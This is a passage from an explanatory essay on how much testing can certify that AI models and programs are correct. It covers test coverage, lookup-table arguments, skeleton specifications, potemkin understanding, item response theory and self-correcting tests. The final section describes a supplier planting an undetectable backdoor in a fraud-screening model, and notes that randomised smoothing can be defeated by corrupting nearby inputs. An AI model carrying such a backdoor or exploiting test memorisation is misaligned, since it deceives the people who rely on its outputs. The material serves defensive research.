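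A slightly wrong assumption about interactions can leave many combinations untested. Eight tests can cover at most eight of the 16 settings of any four features, and less than 1% of the settings of any ten. If a fault occurs only when all 20 features have particular values, only testing every combination is sure to find it.

For a language model, the list of features is an assumption. The shop's features describe what a conversation is about, but the model responds to its exact words. Angell and colleagues found that a paraphrase can greatly raise the chance of a harmful response, and such a paraphrase might not change any of the shop's 20 features. The tester can add features for length, tone or spelling with almost no extra tests, but has no way to know when the list is complete.

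### Small size

The lookup table that holds a conversation comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, a team of people writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. A machine stores the list and chooses each reply by finding a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. The machine would pass any test of an hour or less, although all the intelligence in its replies came from the people who wrote the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

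The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a conversation can work as an interactive proof if the judge assumes only that the machine's size is physically possible. In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking random questions that someone without the relevant ability could almost never answer.

This assumption is weak, as a rough calculation shows. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the observable universe could hold at most about 10^120 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English text adds about one bit of information, so the number of sensible texts roughly doubles with every character. Since 10^120 is about 2^399, a table with an entry for every sensible 400-character text the judge might type would use up all of that capacity. Four hundred characters is about 70 words,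 or half a minute of speech. A machine of ordinary size that can sustain a longer conversation on any subject must be working out at least some of its replies.

Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build his machine. His claim was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. A tester, however, is assessing an actual machine and can use any physical facts about it.

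A limit on size therefore excludes wholesale memorisation. How many tests this saves depends on whether the developer could have trained the model on the test questions. If the questions are a fresh random sample, 300 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. But if the developer might have seen the questions, a large model could have memorised the answers. If the model is a program of at most s bits, there are about 2^s possible programs, and each one that fails on more than 1% of inputs has a probability below 0.99^m of passing m random tests. Summing these probabilities shows that about (s·ln 2 + 3)/0.01 tests are enough for 95% confidence that no such failing program would pass them all, even if the developer saw the questions first. That is about 70,000 tests for a program of 1,000 bits, and about nine trillion for a model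 with eight billion weights of 16 bits each.

A size limit is much less useful against single exceptions, because adding one line that specifies an input can make a correct program fail on it. If the correct program takes K bits and each input has n bits, the line needs n bits to specify the input, plus a small number that doesn't depend on the input. The faulty program therefore needs at most about K + n bits. For n = 40, the line adds five bytes and a little code.

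A limit that leaves fewer than n spare bits excludes most exceptions. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) additions of s bits or fewer, so they can create exceptions on fewer than 2^(s+1) inputs. These are the inputs with short descriptions, such as a string of 40 zeros. If a tester somehow knew that the model was the correct program with at most ten bits added, they would have only about 2,000 possible exceptions to test, instead of 1.1 trillion. Each further spare bit doubles this number, much as each extra state did for the refund machine with two inputs.

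A realistic size limit can show that a model is not a lookup table, but nobody has a limit tight enough to show that a real model has no exceptions. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits to specify, about as many as 98 16-bit weights hold. A model with eight billion such weights holds 128 billion bits, so to rule out an exception for a single prompt like this, the tester would need to know the size of the smallest correct model to within about one part in 80 million. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every task, and developers deliberately give networks more weights than the task is known to need.

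### Known parts

Testers can often examine a system's parts separately. *Grey-Box Checking*, by Elkind, Genest and colleagues, studies systems in which the tester knows some components completely and others not at all. If the tester can run each unknown component by itself, testing l unknown components with up to n states each takes at most l × n² × d^n tests in total, where d is again the number of inputs. With three unknown components of up to four states each and two inputs, that is 768 tests. If there is also a known component with five states, the whole system could have 5 × 4³ = 320 states. The worst-case amount of testing for the system as one sealed box would then include a factor of 2^320, or about 10^96.

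Much of this saving depends on being able to test the parts separately. Elkind and colleagues show that when the tester can run only the whole system, a known component can make the unknown one harder to test than it would be alone. In their construction, the known component accepts only certain long sequences, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs.

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to programs written by AI agents. A user typically describes the behaviour they want, often with tests, and the agent chooses the program's structure, meaning how it divides into modules, data types and functions. The paper proposes that the user also supply a skeleton, which declares these parts and how data may flow between them but leaves the code inside each part to the agent.

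Their first theorem shows that two program skeletons can require different numbers of tests even when they allow the same number of candidate programs. The target program reads d bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first skeleton allows the correct program and any variant that reverses its answer on exactly one nonzero input. The second allows any program that selects some of the bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of those are 1. Each skeleton permits exactly 2^d programs, all with different behaviour. To identify the correct program, the user needs 2^d − 1 tests with the first skeleton but only d with the second, which is 1,048,575 tests compared with 20 when d = 20.

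Golatkar and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the contrast between single-exception models and linear functions over bits. A user who writes the 20 tests that suffice for the bit-selecting structure cannot know whether the agent will use that structure. If the agent allows for an exceptional branch instead, and all programs that fit the tests are equally likely, the chance of getting the correct one is about one in a million.

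Passing the tests is even evidence that the program has an exceptional branch, the structure for which the tests are nearly useless. Suppose both structures are equally likely at first, as are the programs within each. The 20 tests eliminate all but one of the bit-selecting programs, but only 20 of the programs with an exceptional branch. A program that passes is therefore about a million times more likely to have an exceptional branch than to be bit-selecting.

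The second theorem is about a program that reads n bits in n stages, with each stage passing a single bit to the next. Each stage has two input bits, one from outside and one from the previous stage, so a table with four rows describes it completely. A tester who can examine the stages separately needs at most 4n tests, while one who sees only the final output may need to try all 2^n inputs. For 40 stages, that is 160 tests compared with 1.1 trillion.

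The proof uses a fault that works like a combination lock. The program should always output 0, but in a faulty version each stage passes on a 1 until an input bit differs from a secret combination. The signal then stays at 0, so the program outputs 1 only when the input matches the whole combination. With the same starting probabilities as for the single-exception models, the tester again must try about 95% of all inputs to be 95% sure that the program is correct.

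This problem arises because a stage can erase the difference between two earlier histories; having many stages is not enough to cause it. If, at every stage, changing the bit received from the previous stage always changes the bit passed on, n + 1 end-to-end tests identify the program's behaviour.

Even if local tests show that each part is acceptable, the parts may not work together, and the tester then needs end-to-end tests to rule out the bad combinations. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the smallest total number of tests is the lowest sum of local and end-to-end tests across the ways of specifying the parts. End-to-end tests are unnecessary only if every combination of acceptable parts makes an acceptable program.

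Checking each part separately also saves computation. Suppose a program has ten parts and the agent writes each one correctly half the time. Regenerating the whole program until every part is right takes 1,024 attempts on average, while regenerating each part until it is right takes an average of 20 single-part attempts in total. An unreliable checker removes much of this benefit. If the agent writes a correct part 10% of the time and the checker accepts 10% of the incorrect ones, only about 53% of the accepted parts are correct.

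The researchers tested whether skeletons help agents write the intended program. They extracted different kinds of specifications from existing programs and asked agents to rebuild each program without seeing the original. They used four language models and three sets of tasks: 35 problems from SCBench, 13 Python libraries in their own SDDBench, and 20 tasks from ProgramBench. The score was the share of evaluation tests that the rebuilt program passed.

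On SCBench, the mean score rose from 71.7% with only a task description to 89.2% with the best structural specifications. On SDDBench, it rose from 29.0% to 74.2%. Specifications of behaviour alone added at most 9.4 percentage points. Over all three sets, the mean error was 21.0% with the best structural specifications, compared with 40.7% with the best behavioural ones.

In ProgramBench, agents could also run the original program on inputs of their choice, which in principle gave them a complete specification of its behaviour. They still passed only 64.0% of the tests. A skeleton that included a contract for each function, stating what the function requires and guarantees, raised the pass rate to 70.9%, and adding rules that span several functions raised it to 73.7%. Agents with a skeleton and 20 runs of the original program did better than agents with up to 160 well-chosen examples and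 no skeleton.

The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, improved the most. On SCBench, a detailed skeleton raised its score from 67% to 90%. On SDDBench, where it had passed only 21.1% of the tests without one, it passed 79.5%. These scores were within about five to eight points of the best results from the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 1/15 and 1/26 of the cost, excluding the work of producing the skeleton. Contracts that were correct but excessively detailed lowered scores, especially for smaller models.

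These results support the practical advice better than they support the theorems. The researchers extracted the skeletons from working programs, and the richer skeletons describe what each function should do. Those skeletons therefore gave the agents much information about behaviour as well as structure, which a user starting from nothing would have to work out. The scores also measure how well agents rebuild programs, not how many tests a verifier would need to show that a program is correct. Adding tests never brought the average score to 100%, but that could be due to the agents' limited skill as much as to a lack of information in the tests.

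A user of this method imposes a structure on a program and can read the code to see whether the agent kept to it. Even a program without such a structure has statements and branches that a tester can monitor. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculate how many random tests are enough to make it unlikely that further ones will reach new code. They checked their bound on 7,198 units of Java code. Measuring which code the tests reach reveals almost nothing about a typical neural network, because nearly every prompt runs the same code with different numbers.

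A trained network has no declared parts that correspond to steps in its task. Its designers divide it into layers, and a tester with internal access can read the values that pass between them. Each stage in the second theorem needs only four local tests because it receives only two bits, but a layer that receives 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible inputs, far more than there are prompts of 100 tokens. To reduce the tests by a similar amount, the tester would have to find much narrower parts inside the network, such as a few units that carry a digit in addition, and show that nothing else affects their result. Even a small mistake about the connections could hide a fault. If a stage in the theorem also read k bits that the skeleton left out, its table would have 4 × 2^k rows, and the four local tests would cover only four of them.

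## Assuming that a few abilities explain many answers

Teachers certify students with a few dozen questions, although they can't examine the parts of a student's mind one at a time. They assume that a few abilities produce all of a student's answers, so a student who gets the exam questions right would also get thousands of others right. Testers make the same assumption when they give language models exams written for people.

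### Why a short exam can certify a person

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that people misunderstand a concept in only a few systematic ways, out of the countless ways possible. For example, a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Teachers can list such errors and write questions to catch them. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) takes 30 misconceptions about Python from an online catalogue and pairs each with two exam questions, both of which include a wrong answer that matches the misconception.

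In the formal account, X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each string invalid or valid. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must equal f*. It is therefore a certifying set for the hypothesis class F_h.

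Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any poem of three lines, and some accept any poem of 17 syllables. Two poems that aren't haiku are enough to detect all three misunderstandings. One has three lines in a 5-8-5 pattern, which the first two groups accept. The other has 17 syllables in two lines, which the third group accepts. Anyone who rejects both poems must understand the form correctly.

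A machine that rejected every poem would also pass this exam, and so would one that was right about all haiku except those that mention frogs. The exam works for people only because nobody misunderstands haiku in those ways. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models can have, and prove that human keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. They say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation is not f*.

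The condition is stronger than necessary, because an exam works if it rules out every wrong interpretation in F_l, whether or not people share those interpretations. Someone who knew how models misunderstand haiku could write a short exam for them, but no one has catalogued these misunderstandings.

### Do models misunderstand as people do?

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, and their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to apply it.

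| Task | Wrong answers overall | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The table gives the plain error rates. The paper doubles those for the first task, so that guessing would score 1, and reports an overall rate of 0.55. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

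A definition alone is a weak keystone because a student may recite one without being able to apply it. So the researchers tried longer exams that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly.

The second experiment needed no human labels and added two models, o1-mini and o3-mini. It first tested whether each model was consistent. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether that text was an example. Overall, 11% of the judgements contradicted what the model was meant to produce, ranging from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

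The main procedure started from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded versions it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 0.62 and call it a lower bound, because a model may also make an error and then fail to notice it. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong.

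### Criticisms of the potemkin measure

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, even though the paper claims that models fail in ways people don't. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the paper offers no way to prove that a keystone set is sufficient. The post's writer nevertheless doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. That range is too low for two of the tasks, because the post halves all three columns of results, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first.

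Some of the errors may be disagreements about labels. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts hired online decided which biases each post showed. The automated procedure counts a careless slip as much as a misunderstanding. If we read the lower bound as a share of answers, it applies to the 31%, not to the doubled figure.

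The framework assumes that each model has one fixed interpretation, but a model that rejects a third of its own examples in the consistency check may not have one. A short exam can rule out a stable error like the 5-8-5 haiku, but not errors that come and go, for which the tester has to estimate a failure rate.

The experiments give good reason to doubt that a correct definition is enough to verify a model. It is less clear how common the problem is now, because all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on models released in 2026. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites the finding as a reason for caution about using models in place of people in behavioural research, but relies on the original results.

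### Item response theory

Exam designers also use a method with a more modest aim, which is to predict a score. Item response theory assumes that one or a few hidden abilities determine the probability of a correct answer to each question. In a common version with a single ability θ, that probability is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the probability is one half.
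- a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes b.

The theory treats the answers to different questions as independent given θ. With several abilities, a weighted sum of them replaces aθ, and the weights describe which abilities the question draws on. For multiple-choice questions, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing, which is 25% with four options.

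Researchers estimate a and b for every question from the full results of models they have already tested. For a new model, only θ is unknown. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, all with a discrimination of 1, of which 4,000 are easy (b = −1), 4,000 are medium (b = 0) and 2,000 are hard (b = 2). A new model answers 73 out of 100 medium questions correctly, so its θ is about 1. Without asking any of the 6,000 easy and hard questions, the tester can use the formula to predict that the model would get 88% of the easy ones and 27% of the hard ones right, for an overall score of about 70%.

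The standard error of this prediction is about 3.6 percentage points, not much better than the 4.6 points for a plain average over 100 random questions. Better questions would reduce it more. With 100 questions that have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, which this model has an even chance of answering correctly, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. Random sampling would need about 820 questions to match that.

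The tester doesn't know in advance which questions a new model has an even chance of answering. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies computerised adaptive testing to safety benchmarks. This method updates its estimate of the model's ability, θ, after each answer and then picks the most informative question for that estimate. Adaptive testing helps here because the tester is measuring an unknown quantity, but it can't shorten the proof that a correct model is correct on every input.

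All of this assumes that the hidden ability explains the model's answers. Suppose the developer had trained the model on the 2,000 hard questions, and it got 90% of them right. Its true score would be about 82%, and the prediction would be wrong by 12 points. Asking more medium questions would not reveal the error.

### A hundred questions in place of 14,000

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this method to cut the cost of language model benchmarks. They collected the results of 395 models from a public leaderboard and used three-quarters of them to fit a version with several abilities. They then grouped the MMLU questions by their fitted parameters and chose 100 questions to represent the groups. For each new model, they combined a weighted average of its scores on those 100 questions with the theory's predictions for the remaining questions.

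The average error was about two percentage points. In a test on 99 models, the error exceeded four points for only one, which had an extremely low score. The method also worked when the researchers fitted it to older models and tested it on the most recent quarter. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that it could be inaccurate for models that fail easy questions and answer hard ones, or after a rapid rise in capabilities. They advised refitting it regularly.

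In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested that warning on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a small sample of questions. In one set of trials, they drew the models used for fitting and the new models from the same pool. In the other, they fitted each method to the weaker half of the models and used it to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for samples of 100 questions.

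| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with a regression fitted to earlier models | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| The combined method from tinyBenchmarks | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The regression uses earlier models' results to convert answers on the sample into a full score. It was as accurate as any method in the table for models similar to the earlier ones, but very inaccurate for stronger models. The tinyBenchmarks method lost its advantage on stronger models but didn't fail as badly, probably because part of its estimate is an average of the new model's actual answers. Its earlier success with recent models may mean that many of them were no stronger than the older ones.

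The method in the last row predicts the new model's answers from those of earlier models, then adjusts for the average error of those predictions on a random sample. Even if the predictions are useless, the sample keeps the estimate close to the truth. This method was the only one to beat the plain average for stronger models, and only by 0.3 points. Even for similar models, the best methods save few questions. The plain average had an error of 2.1 points with 200 questions, the same as the regression had with 100.

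Two 2026 papers report problems with smaller parts of the method. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found, using results from 12 models, that choosing questions by their informativeness did not reliably recover the full ranking better than choosing them at random, whatever the number of questions. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), versions of the theory with more parameters fitted the data from nine models better than the simplest version did, but predicted held-out answers worse in three of four categories. Both papers used data from very few models.

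Informative questions are also atypical, so the raw score on them can be too low or too high. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), raw accuracy on MMLU questions was about six points too low when they were chosen with a one-parameter version of the theory and eight points too high when they were chosen with a two-parameter version.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between fitted ability and the ordinary safety score. The two measures therefore rank models in nearly the same order, but this doesn't show that either predicts safety outside the benchmarks. On one benchmark, where 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 had fitted abilities nearly five units apart. Models with such high scores differ on few questions, and the size of the gap between them depends heavily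 on the assumed curve.

Predicting single answers is harder than predicting averages. *Beyond Scores* (2026) describes each mathematics question by the detailed abilities it requires and predicts how 41 models will answer questions left out of the fitting. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method ranked them correctly about 81% of the time within a benchmark and 77% to 81% across benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. So a few abilities explain a good deal about which answers will be right, but not enough to certify any particular answer.

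### What the score has to measure

Someone could predict a benchmark score perfectly without knowing what the benchmark measures. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains this with a term from psychology, construct validity. A test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a test of analogies has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict how well someone reasons by analogy in general.

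Item response theory can't establish this, because θ is whatever quantity best explains the pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice benchmark is usually the longest. Then θ might measure a model's tendency to pick long options, and 100 questions would still predict the score on 14,000. A tester could check for this by rewriting the options to be the same length.

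Psychologists learned to run such controls partly from the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He was reading people's expressions to tell when to stop. No number of further questions would have exposed the mistake if every questioner knew the answer and stayed in view.

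Mitchell and Martha Lewis used a similar control on language models. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis reordered the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and gave the new alphabet in the question. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. The ability was therefore less general than the original scores had suggested, at least in those models.

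Her group has also studied whether models that answer correctly use the intended rule. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models simple puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one coloured grid into another, and asked for the new grid and the rule. When a model's grid was correct, its stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This suggests that the models reach correct grids through unintended rules more often than people do, but a stated rule is weak evidence of the rule that produced the grid. Studies cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* found that models' explanations can omit factors that systematically affect their answers.

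### Process or prediction?

Mitchell wants evaluators to take more interest in the mechanisms behind performance. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, goes further and calls for AI evaluation to have its own version of psychology's cognitive revolution. For about half of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists treated observable behaviour as the only scientific evidence, until their successors began to study internal processes again. Konigsberg argues that AI researchers inherited a similar restriction from Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of conversation. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evidence is indispensable, but objects that developers use high scores to claim that a system reasons or understands, when the scores show only that it produces correct outputs.

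This argument is strongest when it draws on what we know about people before we test them. When someone says they are in pain, we already know that they have a nervous system, a childhood and an evolutionary history like our own. Konigsberg points out that we lack this supporting evidence for a machine's words. The same background knowledge helps explain why F_h is small. A teacher can trust a short exam because the student is a person, but a tester needs some other reason to trust the same exam with a model.

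People who think prediction is enough can reply that many decisions require nothing more. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that predicts models' missing scores on 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is. A developer deciding which evaluations to pay for can use these predictions without knowing whether a model understands anything. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a 95% score on a random sample of exam questions predicts a score of about 95% on other questions from the same source, whether or not the model has potemkins. They also note that nobody thinks a program understands vision because it classifies X-rays well. A hospital can still rely on it for the kind of X-rays it was tested on.

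Whether this reply succeeds depends on how familiar the situation is. One version of the shop's assistant might look up the refund period in the policy it receives with each conversation. Another might have learned in training that the answer is 30 days and never use the policy. Because the shop's policy is 30 days, random tests can show that either version is reliable in similar conversations, and the shop doesn't need to know how the assistant gets its answers.

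Suppose the refund period is 14 days in the country where the shop plans to open. The first version will still be right there and the second will always be wrong, but the shop's results at home fit both equally well. Any prediction about the new country therefore depends on a claim about the underlying process. Zhang and colleagues' stronger models present the same problem, because the fitted relationship between a few answers and the full score no longer held for them.

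Konigsberg is therefore right that scores alone don't justify claims about abilities in new situations. But an unusual process can still be reliable. A pocket calculator multiplies quite differently from a person and is more dependable. Konigsberg also cites Block's lookup table, but a user would never notice the difference between two systems that gave identical outputs on every input. The shop's problem is that two systems can agree on the inputs it has tried and differ on others.

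A tester could give the assistant a made-up policy with a refund period of 14 days, much as Mitchell and Lewis supplied a made-up alphabet, and ask the usual questions. The version that ignores the policy would still answer 30 days, so it may be possible to tell the versions apart without looking inside the assistant.

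## Testing the assumption from behaviour alone

A tester who gives the shop's assistant a made-up refund policy is testing an assumption about process, namely that the assistant reads the policy it receives. If the assumption is true, a few questions about the new country's policy may be enough, even though the shop has no conversations from that country to sample. More generally, a tester can first check the process assumption from the model's outputs, then run the short test that is sufficient if the assumption is true. This saves work only if checking the assumption takes less work than testing without it.

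### Testable learning

*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) defines the scheme precisely for an assumption about inputs. A learner sees labelled examples, some mislabelled, and has to find a rule whose error rate is within ε of that of the best rule in some class. For many classes, the known fast learners work only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction). The paper pairs the learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data, and requires two things of the pair.

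- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.
- Composability: if the tester accepts data from some source with probability at least 1/4, the learner meets its guarantee on that source with probability at least 1 − δ.

Repeating the test can bring these thresholds of 3/4 and 1/4 as close to 1 and 0 as anyone wants.

Composability requires the learner's guarantee to hold whenever the tester accepts, even if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Testing whether they are Gaussian would be impossible, because no finite number of samples can establish that a distribution is Gaussian. The samples might come from an enormous list of points that someone drew from a Gaussian in advance.

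Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main positive result is for halfspaces, which are rules that output "yes" if a weighted sum of features passes a threshold. Their tester averages products of a few features and compares these averages with the values a Gaussian would give. They prove that the learner works if the averages match closely enough. For a fixed ε, the resources needed for testing and learning together grow only polynomially with the number of features n.

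Other assumptions take much more computation to check. A monotone function of n bits never switches from 1 to 0 when one of its input bits changes from 0 to 1. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, a known algorithm learns such functions in about 2^√n time, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for this task needs time exponential in n rather than √n.

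Testing the learned rule on fresh data doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the rule is wrong on 25% of new examples. The assumption may have failed and the learner missed an excellent rule, or the assumption may hold and no rule in the class does better. The tester should reject in the first case and accept in the second, but the error rate is the same in both.

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, extended the scheme from learning a function to testing whether it has some property. Their testers can accept, reject or abstain, but must not abstain if the inputs follow the assumed distribution. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), describes the general principle that a "testable" algorithm either gives a correct answer or abstains, and does not abstain when its assumptions hold.

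One of the properties Chen and colleagues study is whether a rule is a conjunction, a list of features that must each be present or absent, like the shop's refund rule. Five tests could certify the refund rule if the tester knew that the assistant followed some conjunction. A tester who doubts this may want to reject any assistant that disagrees with every conjunction on more than a fraction ε of conversations. If all combinations of features are equally common, this takes about 1/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, however many features there are. If the tester knows nothing about how common the combinations are, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of features. Chen and colleagues' tester needs about as few queries as one that assumes equal frequencies, and it abstains when it finds that the frequencies differ in a way that matters.

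However, they also show that even knowing when to abstain can take many queries. When inputs are uniform, a tester can check monotonicity with a number of queries that grows roughly as √n. If the tester must also notice when inputs aren't uniform, and chooses its queries in advance, it needs a number exponential in n^(1/4).

An assistant that passes the conjunction test agrees with some conjunction on most inputs, but not necessarily all. The five tests that follow might land on inputs where it differs from that conjunction, so they are no longer a certifying set. For some specifications, this can be repaired.

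### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published the best-known example in 1993. It applies to linear functions over bits, which output 1 when an odd number of selected input bits are 1. For input strings x and y, x + y is the string with a 1 wherever they differ. Output bits add the same way, so 1 + 1 = 0. A function f is linear exactly when f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y.

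Each round of the test picks x and y at random and checks this equation, which takes three queries. A linear function always passes. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction d of inputs, each round fails with probability at least d. So if 300 rounds all pass, which takes 900 queries, we can be 95% confident that f agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of input bits.

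Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove a slightly weaker bound, and the proof also explains the repair. Suppose the probability q that a round fails is below 2/9.

1. For each x, let every possible y cast a vote, f(y) + f(x + y), for the value at x. Define g(x) as the value with the most votes.
2. Where g(x) differs from f(x), at least half the choices of y make the round fail. So q is at least half the fraction of inputs on which f and g differ, and that fraction is at most 2q.
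3. Take two voters, y and z. Their votes agree if f(y) + f(z) and f(x + y) + f(x + z) are equal. Each of these sums equals f(y + z) except with probability q, so the votes agree with probability above 5/9. If a share P of the votes goes to the winner, two votes agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which exceeds 5/9 only if P is above 2/3. The winner therefore has over two-thirds of the votes at every x.
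4. For any x and y, choose z at random. The equations g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z), g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z) and g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z) each fail with probability below 1/3, so some z satisfies all three. Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), which makes g linear.

So a function that usually passes is close to a linear one. A linear function is determined by its values on the n inputs that contain a single 1. The model might be wrong on exactly those inputs, so the tester should not rely on its direct answers there.

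To find the value at any input x, the tester instead picks a random string r and computes f(x + r) − f(r), where subtracting bits is the same as adding them. Let ℓ be the linear function close to f. Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any input, although the two are related. If f is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, each query has at most a 1% chance of returning a wrong value, so both are right with probability at least 98%. When both are right, the result is ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r), which equals ℓ(x). This works for every x, including those where f is wrong, because the calculation almost never queries f at x itself. Taking the majority of 15 such calculations reduces the chance of error to less than one in a billion.

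For 40-bit inputs, the procedure takes about 2,100 queries, 900 to test linearity and 1,200 to find 40 corrected values. If those values match the specification, the corrected program is reliable on each of the 1.1 trillion inputs. A model with a single exception at x₀ passes these tests almost every time, but the corrected program still gives the right answer at x₀ unless r is x₀ or all zeros, which has a probability of two in 1.1 trillion.

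The procedure uses the original model as a component in a new program, without verifying the model itself. The tester can trust the new program provided that the model answers each query independently of the others. A model that remembered both x + r and r could recover x and give false answers for particular values of x.

The linearity test also requires the tester to choose the inputs, so someone who has only a small log of past conversations can't run it. Thirty random 40-bit strings are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of others, so some linear function fits whatever outputs the model gives on them. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, cite a 2019 theorem by Blais and Yoshida on what such a person can test. A fixed number of random samples is enough, however long the inputs are, only for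 properties that essentially depend on the function's average value within each of a fixed number of groups of inputs. These properties include failure rates but not linearity.

### Repairing a model that nobody can inspect

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply self-correction to machine learning. They imagine a tax office that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve a fraudulent return if the address is changed in a small, secret way. Earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues propose removing backdoors without first detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands without first finding the germs.

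Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so if the user repeats this with a new u each time, the majority answer is almost always right.

Goldwasser and colleagues' results for machine learning cover data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Their queries are spread over the ordinary input distribution, where a supplier can't corrupt many answers without lowering the model's measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a common alternative, queries the model at points close to the input instead, so a supplier can control the model's answer to one input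 by also corrupting its answers at all the nearby points.

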